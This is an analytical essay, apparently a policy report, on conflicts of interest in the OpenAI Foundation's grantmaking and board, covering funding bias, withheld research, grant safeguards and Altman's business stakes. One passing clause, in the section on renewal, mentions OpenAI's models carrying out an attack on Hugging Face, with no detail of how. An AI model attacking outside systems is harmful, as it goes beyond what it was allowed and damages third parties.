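The true share is probably higher. The researchers could also check the published CVs of the journals' academic editors, and public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which those editors received company funding. About a third of the articles with an academic editor were handled by an editor with a tie, and none of the articles mentioned it. When the researchers added an estimate for anonymous reviewers, about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That figure is rough because the estimate relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to let journals name them. The definition of a tie is also broad. It covers both writing one paper with a Google employee and depending on a Google grant, which is a much stronger tie.

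The study also found that ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This suits the companies, because research on users puts less blame on the product. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the money had changed what researchers studied or had gone to people who already studied those subjects.

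The two explanations have much the same result for the public. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can distort a whole field by funding honest researchers whose methods or interests suit it. These researchers then publish more, get promoted and train students. An AI foundation could do this without meaning to. Suppose it funds ten good studies of how parents can limit teenagers' use of chatbots and none of whether the chatbots are designed to keep teenagers talking. Every study could be accurate, but together they would make the problem look like one for parents to solve.

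The same paper gives an example of differing standards of proof. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a result if there was less than a 10% chance of getting one like it by luck. A later study of the 2020 US election, by Meta and academics, used a stricter test. The researchers found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but treated the result as not significant, although it would have passed the looser test. Stricter tests are good practice when researchers examine many outcomes at once, so the inconsistency doesn't prove a motive.

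Evidence on AI research is thinner. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that papers with industry funding were becoming more common and more influential, and that they drew on a narrower range of earlier work than other papers. This shows that company money reaches much of the field's best-known research, but companies also have the best computers and can pay for the best people, which could explain the influence. A closer equivalent of the Cochrane review would test whether company-funded testers report fewer problems than independent ones in safety tests of the same AI models.

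### When grantees stay quiet

Withheld research is harder to measure than slanted research because there is usually nothing to read. In an older survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, a fifth had delayed publishing some of their work for more than six months, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. Of those, 28% had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome results, which is about one in 18 of all the scientists surveyed. The figure includes people who censored themselves as well as those whose sponsors told them to wait.

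OpenAI's funding of newsrooms raises the same worry. Richard Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) estimated that OpenAI had given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. Some of it came through the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, and some through two journalism charities that have paid Tofel for advice. Many newsrooms badly need these sums, which are trivial for OpenAI.

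Tofel wrote that the more money is on offer, "the greater the temptation not to bite the hand offering it". He didn't tell newsrooms to refuse the grants, and he said he had often seen editors resist pressure from funders. He wanted newsrooms to tell readers when an AI company had ultimately paid for a project, even through a charity, and to spend correspondingly more on investigating AI companies. He gave no example of a newsroom that had softened or dropped a story about OpenAI, though a story that an editor quietly decided not to pursue would be very hard to find. His warning is therefore an experienced insider's judgment about incentives.

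Tofel also expects the money to stop eventually, as Facebook's support for news did. If he is right, newsrooms that use it to pay permanent staff are most at risk. A newsroom that spends a grant on a one-year project can criticise OpenAI the next year without having to lay anyone off.

Small grants can also worry critics. In late 2025 OpenAI launched a $2 million programme for research on the harms of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that some observers called this "grantwashing" because it could give researchers a conflict of interest without paying for work on the largest risks. That fear is reasonable, but refusing to fund such research would also draw fair criticism.

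OpenAI has also pressured critics by means unrelated to grants. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation. The company wanted internal messages about their organising and funding, and was looking for links to Musk.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was paying for a campaign against it, since he was suing it for $134 billion. But nonprofit leaders saw its subpoenas as intimidation. Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and staff time, which a small charity may not have. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's own nonprofit advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing". The San Francisco Foundation received one, but its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, kept criticising OpenAI's structure in public. It is harder to know whether smaller groups decided to say nothing.

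PICO California's experience is the best evidence that company money doesn't change what grantees say. PICO, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, but the OpenAI Foundation still chose it for a $450,000 grant. Its executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. PICO could spend the money on its general work, and the application was fairly light. McKellar said PICO would stay active in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more.

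This counts against the idea that the foundation only funds its friends or buys their silence through contracts, but it is weaker evidence about self-censorship. McKellar spoke soon after the award, before PICO had to think about a renewal. Asking for more grants is also one of the easier criticisms for a foundation to hear, and asking it to remove Sam Altman from its board would be a harder test.

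PICO is also only one of more than 200 grantees in that round. A researcher could learn much more by comparing what all of them said about OpenAI before and after their grants with what rejected applicants said over the same period. If the grantees became noticeably quieter and the others didn't, that would be good evidence that the money had an effect. The foundation could make this study possible by giving researchers confidential access to its list of rejected applicants.

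## How can grant decisions be kept apart from the company's interests?

A funder makes at least seven decisions about a grant. It chooses a field, invites applications, reviews them, approves some, writes the contracts, sets the terms for publishing the results and decides whether to renew. The company's interests can influence any of these decisions, and a safeguard on one may not protect the others. For example, an outside panel could judge every application fairely even though the call for applications excluded every topic that might embarrass the company.

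OpenAI has two grantmakers that are easy to confuse. The OpenAI Foundation gives away charitable money, while the company, OpenAI Group PBC, also funds some research. Critics called the company's $2 million programme on AI and mental health "grantwashing". OpenAI (2025) told applicants that the company funded and ran it separately from the foundation's programmes. The company is also funding a $5 million programme on teenagers, announced in September 2026. The published rules of these two programmes show where a funder's commercial interests can influence grant decisions, and the foundation plans to fund research on some of the same subjects.

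### Choosing the field and writing the call

Philip Morris gained most of its influence over the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World by setting the charity's purpose before anyone applied for a grant. An AI foundation's choice of which fields to fund deserves the same scrutiny, but it is hard to judge because there is a good public reason to fund almost any field.

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million in grants for open scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argued in *Public Data for Health* that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. That is a sound case for charity, but the programme will also make AI more useful to biologists, which helps every company that sells AI, including OpenAI. The foundation could help outsiders judge how much this benefit influenced its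 decision by publishing the other fields it considered and its reasons for rejecting them.

A guaranteed minimum for research on AI's harms would be a stronger safeguard, because staff wouldn't have to defend that money every year against projects the company would prefer. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) proposed that AI companies commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety research. The model is the Human Genome Project, which set aside a similar share for ethical, legal and social questions. Five percent of the foundation's planned $1 billion budget would be $50 million a year, or 25 times the total for the company's mental health programme. Only research on commercial AI products should count towards the minimum. Otherwise the foundation could meet it with biosecurity grants, which are valuable but unlikely to embarrass OpenAI.

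The wording of a call for proposals also influences what researchers choose to study. OpenAI's mental health call gave nine examples of possible topics, such as how chatbots should respond to grief and whether their safeguards recognize slang. Most were about making the product respond better, and none was about how often using a chatbot makes someone's illness worse. OpenAI told applicants they could propose other topics, but researchers competing for money tend to stay close to the examples.

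The later call on teenagers was better in this respect, since it invited research on how different patterns of AI use relate to young people's development. But one of the criteria in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) was how well a project "complements OpenAI's internal research agenda", which gives applicants a reason to ask questions the company is already asking. OpenAI also said it might prefer research involving ChatGPT. This could produce useful evidence about a product many teenagers use, or free product research for the company, depending on which studies OpenAI chooses.

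If people outside the company wrote the call for proposals, they could drop the criterion about the company's agenda. The funder could also keep some money for proposals that don't fit any call, because its staff may not have thought of the most awkward questions.

### Reviewing and approving applications

OpenAI's staff reviewed the mental health applications, and a panel of "internal experts and advisors" is judging those on teenagers. More than 1,000 people or teams applied to the mental health programme, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). Grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000. If the average was $50,000, the programme could fund 40 projects, enough for fewer than one in 25 applicants.

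When a foundation rejects nearly all proposals, a reviewer can reject one that threatens the company's interests without anyone noticing. Outside reviewers would make this less likely if staff couldn't ignore their rankings. One workable rule is that staff must fund proposals in order of the reviewers' scores unless they write down a reason for skipping one. Directors who serve only on the foundation's board could then read those reasons.

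The funder should also publish the grounds on which it may reject a proposal, such as weak methods, excessive cost or duplication of other work. To protect applicants' privacy, it could publish totals instead of names, most usefully as success rates by subject. If proposals to study harms from OpenAI's products succeeded 1% of the time, while proposals on other subjects with similar scores succeeded 5% of the time, the funder would need to explain the difference.

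The OpenAI Foundation has been making large grants while still building its approval system. In 2026 it advertised for a head of grant operations, who would write its grantmaking policies, set up its controls and report to the chief financial officer. The advert, *Head of Grant Operations*, lists checking the reputation of possible grantees among the duties. Large funders do this routinely to avoid giving money to fraudsters or to organisations that mistreat people, but a researcher known for attacking OpenAI could also look like a reputational risk. The foundation's policy should state that criticism of the company doesn't count against an applicant.

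The company should have no veto over a grant and no advance look at the applications. Even with that rule, if the foundation's full board approves a grant, most of the people voting are company directors. The board could avoid this by letting directors who serve only on the foundation's board and some outside experts decide on any grant that might affect the company's products.

### Contracts and publication

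Coca-Cola's contracts with universities showed that a right to publish is worth little if the funder can end a study before there is anything to publish. A good research contract therefore also guarantees payment until the study ends, whatever the early results, and lets the researchers keep their data.

OpenAI's programme on teenagers falls short of this standard, at least in its published rules. Grantees must send the company an update in the first three months of 2027, including early findings "where appropriate", and a final report later. The company encourages them to publish but doesn't require it. A researcher with unwelcome results could therefore meet every requirement by reporting them to OpenAI and leaving them unpublished.

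There is a good argument for some early reporting. If a researcher discovers that ChatGPT is encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves, the company should hear about it that day. But a contract can require urgent warnings without giving the company early access to other results. Progress reports could cover recruitment and spending, and the company could see the other results when everyone else does.

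OpenAI has since backed a project with better terms, committing $2 million in November 2026 to an international research network on AI and children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* states that the research teams will control their conclusions and that negative or inconclusive findings will also be published. The company evidently accepts those terms, so the foundation would have little excuse for offering its own grantees weaker ones.

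The size of a grant also affects its independence, because a team that can't afford a good study may produce an inconclusive one. Matias and Epps compared OpenAI's maximum grant of $100,000 for mental health research with the median grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024. They argued that underfunded studies add to the uncertainty that helps companies avoid liability. The programme on teenagers allows up to $1 million per project, which largely resolves the complaint about the size of individual grants, but its $5 million total would pay for only five projects of that size.

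Matias and Epps also wrote that bereaved families who blame technology companies won't talk to scientists who take those companies' money. No contract can solve this, and foundation money might not help much either, since the foundation and the company are both called OpenAI and a grieving parent has little reason to distinguish between them.

Community groups need different terms from researchers. The 2026 People-First AI Fund's grants are unrestricted, so a legal aid charity can spend the money on rent or salaries, and the foundation has fewer ways to direct its work. The fund gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits that are exploring how AI could help their communities, or about $307,000 each on average. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the previous year's grants went to 208 groups, which works out at about $195,000 each.

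The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the fund as "product-agnostic" and lets grantees choose any AI tool, or none. This removes the most obvious worry, that the grants are vouchers for ChatGPT. But the fund will probably still win OpenAI some customers by encouraging charities to try AI. The foundation could measure this by comparing the share of grantees that become paying OpenAI customers with the share among similar charities without grants. If grantees were no more likely to become customers, the "product-agnostic" description would be much more convincing.

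### Paying for tests of OpenAI's own models

The foundation's AI resilience programme, which Taylor said would support independent testing of AI models, could pay for research that directly hurts the company. For example, a university team might ask for $1 million to test whether ChatGPT's protections for teenagers fail in long conversations.

Even if the foundation approved the grant, the company could weaken the study by refusing to share its records. Matias and Epps regard this as a central failing of the mental health programme, because OpenAI withheld usage data that researchers needed more than small grants. An independent team could still test ChatGPT as an ordinary customer, but couldn't see how often real teenagers have the kind of conversation it was studying.

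Unlike other funders, the foundation could argue that the free support the company owes it should include access to data for its grantees, with protections for users' privacy. The request would help show how independent the foundation is, because if the company refused, the directors who sit on both boards would have to decide whether to make their own company hand over evidence against itself.

OpenAI already gives some outsiders unusual access. In November 2026, it announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If the foundation paid for such work through an outside panel and the company supplied only the access,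 an assessor would have less reason to worry that a harsh report would cost it money, though it might still worry about losing access.

### Would the company have paid anyway?

A foundation can choose a good project by a fair process and still benefit the company by paying for it. If the company would otherwise have paid the same amount, the grant saves the company money and gives the project nothing extra. A substitution test means working out what the company would have done if the foundation had refused.

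The grant to RAISE US is a useful test case. Former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched the nonprofit in June 2026 to help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that the OpenAI Foundation was a founding partner, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be using company money.

Those other companies provide the best public evidence because they show what a technology company does when Raimondo asks for help and it has no enormously rich charity to pay instead. Anthropic is the closest comparison, since it also develops frontier models and is worried about their effect on jobs. If OpenAI had stayed out of the coalition, its absence would have been conspicuous because its main rival had joined.

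RAISE US also presented the gift in a way that suggests it saw little difference between the two OpenAI organisations. Its launch announcement, reproduced in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), lists the OpenAI Foundation among "leading technology companies". Sam Altman supplied the supporting statement under his title as the company's chief executive. He could also speak for the foundation as one of its directors, but using his company title made the gift look like the company's.

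There is, however, good evidence that the grant serves a charitable purpose. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*, the foundation had its own programme on AI's economic effects, meant to help workers and communities through "near-term disruption". RAISE US fits that plan well, and charities with no AI products to sell, such as the Rockefeller Foundation and Arnold Ventures, also support it. But this doesn't show whether the company would have funded RAISE US if the foundation had not.

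Records from before the grant would settle the question much better:

| What the company would have paid | Evidence that would support this answer | What the foundation should do |
|---|---|---|
| The full amount | RAISE US asked the company first, and the company set money aside but withdrew it when the foundation agreed to pay | Leave the gift to the company |
| Part of it | The company planned a smaller gift, or similar companies gave less than the foundation | Pay only the difference |
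| Nothing | The company refused before the foundation considered the request, and the foundation's staff chose RAISE US over other jobs charities | Pay if the grant is the best use of the money |

Outsiders can't yet calculate how much the foundation's giving saves the company, because RAISE US isn't disclosing individual donations. Allen (2026) reported this in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*, when the group's total commitments had passed $735 million. Suppose the foundation gave $50 million and the company would otherwise have given $20 million. Then $20 million of charitable money would have done nothing but save the company that amount. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so roughly $15 million of that saving would benefit Microsoft, employees and other investors.

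I would be too generous to OpenAI if I relied on the company's budget alone when reading the public evidence. A company that expects its foundation to pay has no reason to set money aside, so an empty budget line proves little. Whenever a request would also benefit the company, the foundation could first ask what the company will contribute, and the foundation-only directors could decide whether the answer is reasonable. For RAISE US, a reasonable answer would probably have included some contribution from OpenAI.

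The source of the money also affects what RAISE US can do with it. Its Policy Lab, which will recommend policies on AI and jobs, won't receive corporate funding, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). If RAISE US counts the OpenAI Foundation as a philanthropy, the foundation's money could pay for the lab while Anthropic's could not. RAISE US could prevent this by treating any foundation that controls an AI company as a corporate donor.

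### Putting another body between the money and the decision

An AI company or its foundation can also hand the choice of grantees to somebody else. The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston that studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each typically paid about half of its core budget. A committee of outside scientists chooses the studies, and a second committee that played no part in choosing them reviews the results.

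The institute's best-known test came after industry groups attacked two large American studies that linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. It paid a new team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it published findings that largely confirmed the original results. The findings supported tighter pollution limits, which carmakers had reason to dislike. No AI company's fund can yet offer this kind of evidence of independence, though one case doesn't prove that carmakers' money never influenced the institute.

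| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Four AI companies and philanthropic partners | Governments, charities and companies | The US government and the motor industry |
| Who runs the selection? | The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body | The UK AI Security Institute, with expert advisers | A committee of outside scientists |
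| Who can stop the money? | The companies, by not refilling the fund | The British government, or any other backer for its own share | Either sponsor, for its own share |
| What becomes public? | Grantees and their projects | Backers and funded projects | Full study reports, with the reviewers' commentary |

The AI Safety Fund offers the least separation of the three. When it began in 2023, the Meridian Institute ran it with an advisory committee that was to include outside experts and people from AI companies. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, now manages the money. The fund may still choose excellent research, but a grantee who embarrassed all four companies would have to seek more money from an organisation those companies control.

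The Alignment Project is further from the companies because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, decides which projects to fund. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, so the project could survive without it. However, the institute also tests AI companies' models and depends largely on the companies' cooperation to see those models before release. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, regardless of OpenAI's contribution to the project.

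The Health Effects Institute's main advantage is that its sponsors, who are regulators and carmakers, often disagree about pollution rules. Each gains from evidence the other can't easily dismiss, and neither can take control of the institute without driving the other away. Four AI companies with similar products don't restrain one another in the same way when a finding is bad for all of them.

Joint funders might keep one company's interests out of grant decisions when a finding is bad for only one of them. In October 2026, OpenAI pledged $5 million towards a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and science. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reported that the effort would pay mathematicians to evaluate research produced by AI. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges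 $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to mathematicians' anger. Anthropic might welcome the discovery of an error in one of OpenAI's papers, and the Simons Foundation sells no AI. If the Simons Foundation chose the mathematicians, the effort could be a good small model for testing other claims about AI.

The OpenAI Foundation could set up something similar for research on AI products. It might promise $50 million a year for ten years to an institute with its own board, and invite governments or rival companies to match the money. The $500 million total would be 0.25% of the foundation's $200 billion stake. The foundation would give up the chance to shape the research, which would benefit less from Zaremba's knowledge of how AI models fail. That would be a loss for technical research, but a smaller one for studies of whether chatbots harm people, which rely more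 on the knowledge of psychologists and doctors.

An intermediary also can't correct a badly chosen purpose. The Health Effects Institute can publish everything it learns about exhaust fumes, but its sponsors didn't create it to ask whether cities should have fewer cars. An AI institute created to make chatbots safer for teenagers might never study whether teenagers would be better off without them.

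### Who decides on renewal

A funder that controls renewal can influence its grantees even if it uses outside reviewers, offers generous contracts and never asks to see a draft. Some grantees may avoid a subject because they wrongly think it would annoy the funder, but the effect on their work is the same as if they were right.

Longer grants reduce this pressure for a while. A laboratory with five years of guaranteed funding can publish bad news in its first year and still have four years to find another funder. By the fifth year, its staff have the same worries as people on annual grants. The foundation could let an outside panel decide on renewal, using criteria published before the first grant began. It could also limit its share of a grantee's income to, say, 20%, so that losing the grant wouldn't close the organisation. Small charities might struggle to raise the other 80%, so the limit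 would suit university research better than community groups.

Researchers also need other sources of funding. O'Connor (2026), in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, raised concerns about accepting Anthropic's offer of $200 million to the "funding-starved social sciences". A sociologist whose government grants have dried up can't risk losing a funder the way a sociologist with three possible funders can.

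Some alternatives also depend on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their stock-market listings. Those donors won't answer to the OpenAI Foundation, and some may be eager to fund its critics. But many will have made their money from AI companies' shares, and as long as they hold those shares, research findings that hurt the companies will also make the donors poorer.

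## What does a conflict-of-interest policy do, and when does it fail?

Many safeguards on grants depend on people stepping aside from decisions in which they have a stake. A conflict-of-interest policy sets the rules for this. It works well if one director has a private interest and the rest of the board doesn't, but it fails if most of the directors have the same conflict or if the foundation itself has a conflict.

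### The parts of a policy

Suppose a charity's director owns a fifth of a software firm that wants to sell the charity a $500,000 system for tracking grants. Under the US tax authority's sample policy, the director must tell the other directors about the stake and then leave while they decide whether it creates a conflict. If they find one, the director may return to argue for the contract but must leave again before the others discuss it and vote. They then consider whether the charity could get a better deal elsewhere with reasonable effort. If not, they may approve the contract by majority vote, provided they find it fair and in the charity's interest.

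The search for alternatives is probably the most valuable step. Without it, honest directors may approve a bad contract because they have seen only the one their conflicted colleague brought them.

The minutes must record who had an interest, who was present for the vote and what alternatives the board discussed. Directors sign a statement each year that they have read the policy and agree to follow it. If the board suspects that someone hid an interest, it must hear that person's explanation before disciplining them.

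The sample policy covers only financial interests, though it defines them broadly. They include shares that a director holds indirectly or through a relative, and pay from any business dealing with the charity. But if the software firm belonged to the director's closest friend, the policy would not require the director to declare the friendship.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, used a wider definition. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* requires staff who investigate grants to list close friends, romantic partners, former employers and mentors whose interests might overlap with their work. The rules on personal investments also cover bets on PredictIt, a political prediction market.

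| | US tax authority's sample | Open Philanthropy | What OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Directors, main officers and members of powerful board committees | All staff, with extra rules for grant investigators | Directors and officers |
| What counts? | Financial interests, including indirect ones | Financial interests and close personal or professional ties | "Potential conflicts", with no public definition |
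| When must people disclose? | Before the board considers a deal | As soon as they can foresee a conflict, with lists updated at least yearly | When a potential conflict arises, and on a yearly form |
| Who decides? | The remaining directors | The legal team, consulting leaders where grants are involved | The Audit Committee oversees the policy, but it isn't public who decides each case |
| What can follow? | Withdrawal from the discussion and vote | Telling the approvers, an independent review or full withdrawal | Not public |
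| What if someone hides an interest? | Discipline, after a hearing | It may count as a performance issue | Not public |

The wider definition would cover conflicts at the OpenAI Foundation that the sample policy might not. Wojciech Zaremba and Anna Makanju, who run two of its grant programmes, would have to list OpenAI as a former employer even if they had sold all their shares. The lawyers could then ask an independent reviewer to assess any grant that might help or hurt the company.

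Open Philanthropy also told its staff that it would never hold excessive disclosure against them. The rule is sensible because people tend to underestimate their own conflicts, and a lawyer can do nothing about a serious conflict that nobody mentions. Dismissing a harmless disclosure takes the lawyer only a few minutes.

The weak point of a conflict-of-interest policy is who rules on each conflict. In-house lawyers can easily tell a junior employee to let a colleague handle a grant, but they would find it much harder to tell the chief executive to do the same, since the chief executive may be able to fire them. When a leader has a conflict, people whose jobs don't depend on that leader need to decide what to do about it.

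### How a funder disclosed its ties to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

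Few funders publish such personal details, and the disclosure helps readers judge the rest of the case for the grant. For example, Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI and its rival DeepMind best fitted its criteria, and it based that judgment largely on its technical advisers' views. Readers who know that two of those advisers worked at OpenAI will give the judgment less weight.

However, Open Philanthropy doesn't explain in its account what anyone did about these ties. It doesn't say who approved the grant, whether Karnofsky took part in the decision, or whether the two researchers gave an opinion on their own employer. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the account before publication. An outsider can't tell from the account whether the grant went through a careful independent review.

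Disclosures like this one go out of date quickly because the field is small and people move between organizations. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A yearly update would include changes like these.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its policy

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies, but the public can't read those policies. The California Attorney General's memorandum calls for "robust" policies across "the OpenAI enterprise", which includes both the foundation and the company. It doesn't define "robust" or specify which interests count as conflicts, who must withdraw from a decision or what happens to someone who breaks the rules. It also doesn't require OpenAI to publish anything about the policies.

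This vagueness would make the promise hard to enforce. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge would have to decide what "robust" means. OpenAI could defend almost any written policy that resembled other companies' policies. A requirement that dual directors withdraw from deals between the foundation and the company would have been much easier to test.

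The memorandum also requires the company to set up three committees made up entirely of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI hadn't publicly confirmed that the committees existed or named their members. The group rated compliance with this requirement as "uncertain", which is fair because OpenAI may have complied without announcing it.

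For years, OpenAI's tax returns stated that the public could see its conflict-of-interest policy. Wired reported in January 2024 that when it asked for the policy, OpenAI declined and said its practice had changed. In its 2024 return, OpenAI reported that it made no documents public "except as required by law". As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had since published the policy.

There are good reasons to keep directors' completed yearly forms private, since they might list a spouse's investments or a relative's job. But OpenAI could publish the blank form and the policy without revealing anyone's personal information.

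OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may force the company to publish more about its conflicts of interest. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which its insiders have a material interest, and to describe how it reviews them. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company's first filing was confidential. Investors must get a public version before the shares go on sale. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the listing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments. These rules would cover the company's policy, but the foundation could still keep its own private.

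### The dealings that test the policy

Altman's largest known financial interests are in companies that do business with OpenAI. A document shown in court during the Musk trial listed his holdings in nine such companies at the end of 2025. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). His two largest stakes were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, and $633 million in the payments company Stripe.

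By comparison, OpenAI's related organisations paid Altman $65,638 in 2024, according to OpenAI's return. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he also confirmed in court that he has an indirect stake in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator. The sample policy would require him to declare that stake too.

Helion is the most serious case because of the size of Altman's stake. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. Helion agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy in the future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign the agreement. He left Helion's board in March 2026, when the two companies were exploring a larger deal.

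In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. Helion's private valuation was $5.4 billion, according to Reuters, and by that figure Altman's stake was nearly a third of the company. At $35 billion, his stake would have been worth about $11 billion on paper, before allowing for any new shares. The letter also cited reports that some OpenAI employees avoided an internal discussion of the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

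If Altman's account of the 2024 agreement is accurate, he followed the usual rules on signing and voting. But a conflicted chief executive can influence a deal long before the vote, by suggesting the partner and telling colleagues the deal is a good idea. Employees who know the chief executive wants a deal may find it hard to recommend another supplier. A stronger policy would have barred Altman from vouching for Helion and put someone else in charge of comparing it with other sources of power.

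Altman's part in OpenAI's May 2024 content deal with Reddit is harder to reconcile with a strict policy. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations, because his Reddit holdings had been worth over $600 million when Reddit went public earlier that year. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that other people were in the room with him, which he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Board approval is a safeguard, but recusal normally means that the conflicted person isn't in the room. Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025.

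Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, was worth only $3.2 million. Reuters put the contract at $10 billion, while *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, put it at $20 billion. If Cerebras had doubled in value, he would have gained less than 0.2% of what he already had in the nine companies. According to the site, Adam D'Angelo, a dual director, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also own Cerebras shares. Small stakes can therefore reduce the number of people free to decide, even when each is too small to influence its owner.

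Bret Taylor has a continuing conflict of interest because he chairs OpenAI and heads Sierra, which is an OpenAI customer and one of its "Frontier Partners". OpenAI's prices, its choice of partners and its decisions about which products to build itself could all affect Sierra. Taylor could withdraw from a vote on Sierra's contract, but if he withdrew from every discussion of prices and products, he would miss much of OpenAI's business.

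*OpenAI Report Card* calls these dealings "a pattern of self-dealing". The public evidence shows a pattern of conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show that OpenAI paid too much or got too little. OpenAI is a public charity's business, so it is allowed to deal with insiders at a fair price. Altman has rejected Musk's claims and said he withdrew from key discussions.

These are mostly the company's deals, though they affect the foundation as an owner.

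| Decision | Competing interest | Whose decision is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helion energy agreement and Reddit content deal, 2024 | Altman's stakes | OpenAI's, when the nonprofit's board still governed the whole business |
| Any larger Helion deal, 2026 | Altman's stake | The company's |
| Cerebras computing contract | Stakes held by Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo | The company's |
| Sierra's terms as a customer and partner | Taylor runs Sierra | The company's |
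| Free staff and technology for the foundation | Nine directors serve both organisations | Both, with the foundation's board deciding disputes |
| Sale of the foundation's OpenAI shares | Nine directors also serve the company | The foundation's |

If the company overpaid by 10% on a $10 billion contract, it would lose $1 billion. The foundation has a 26% stake, so its share of that loss would be $260 million, more than six times what it gave away in 2025. The foundation therefore has a strong interest in the company's conflict-of-interest policy, and it can replace directors who don't enforce it.

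### When too many directors have to leave the room

Withdrawing from a decision can work when it concerns Helion, because Altman is the only director known to have a large stake in the company. It works much less well when the foundation's interests conflict with OpenAI's, because nine of the foundation's directors sit on both boards. For example, OpenAI might refuse the foundation's request for data on how teenagers use ChatGPT. The foundation's board has the final say, but if all nine withdrew, only Zico Kolter and Christiano would be left.

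In March 2025 Delaware rewrote the part of its corporate law that protects conflicted deals from lawsuits over breach of duty. Disinterested directors can protect a deal by approving it in good faith, informed of the important facts and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee must approve the deal or recommend it to the board. The committee must have at least two members, and the board must have determined that each is disinterested.

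The rule covers nonprofits as well as businesses. Delaware applies most of its corporate code to corporations without stock, such as the OpenAI Foundation, and treats their members like stockholders. It doesn't let nonprofits put the deal to a vote of disinterested stockholders, as businesses can. That wouldn't help the foundation anyway, because its only members are its directors, according to OpenAI's 2024 return. If the foundation didn't use a committee, its directors could still defend a deal by proving that it was fair.

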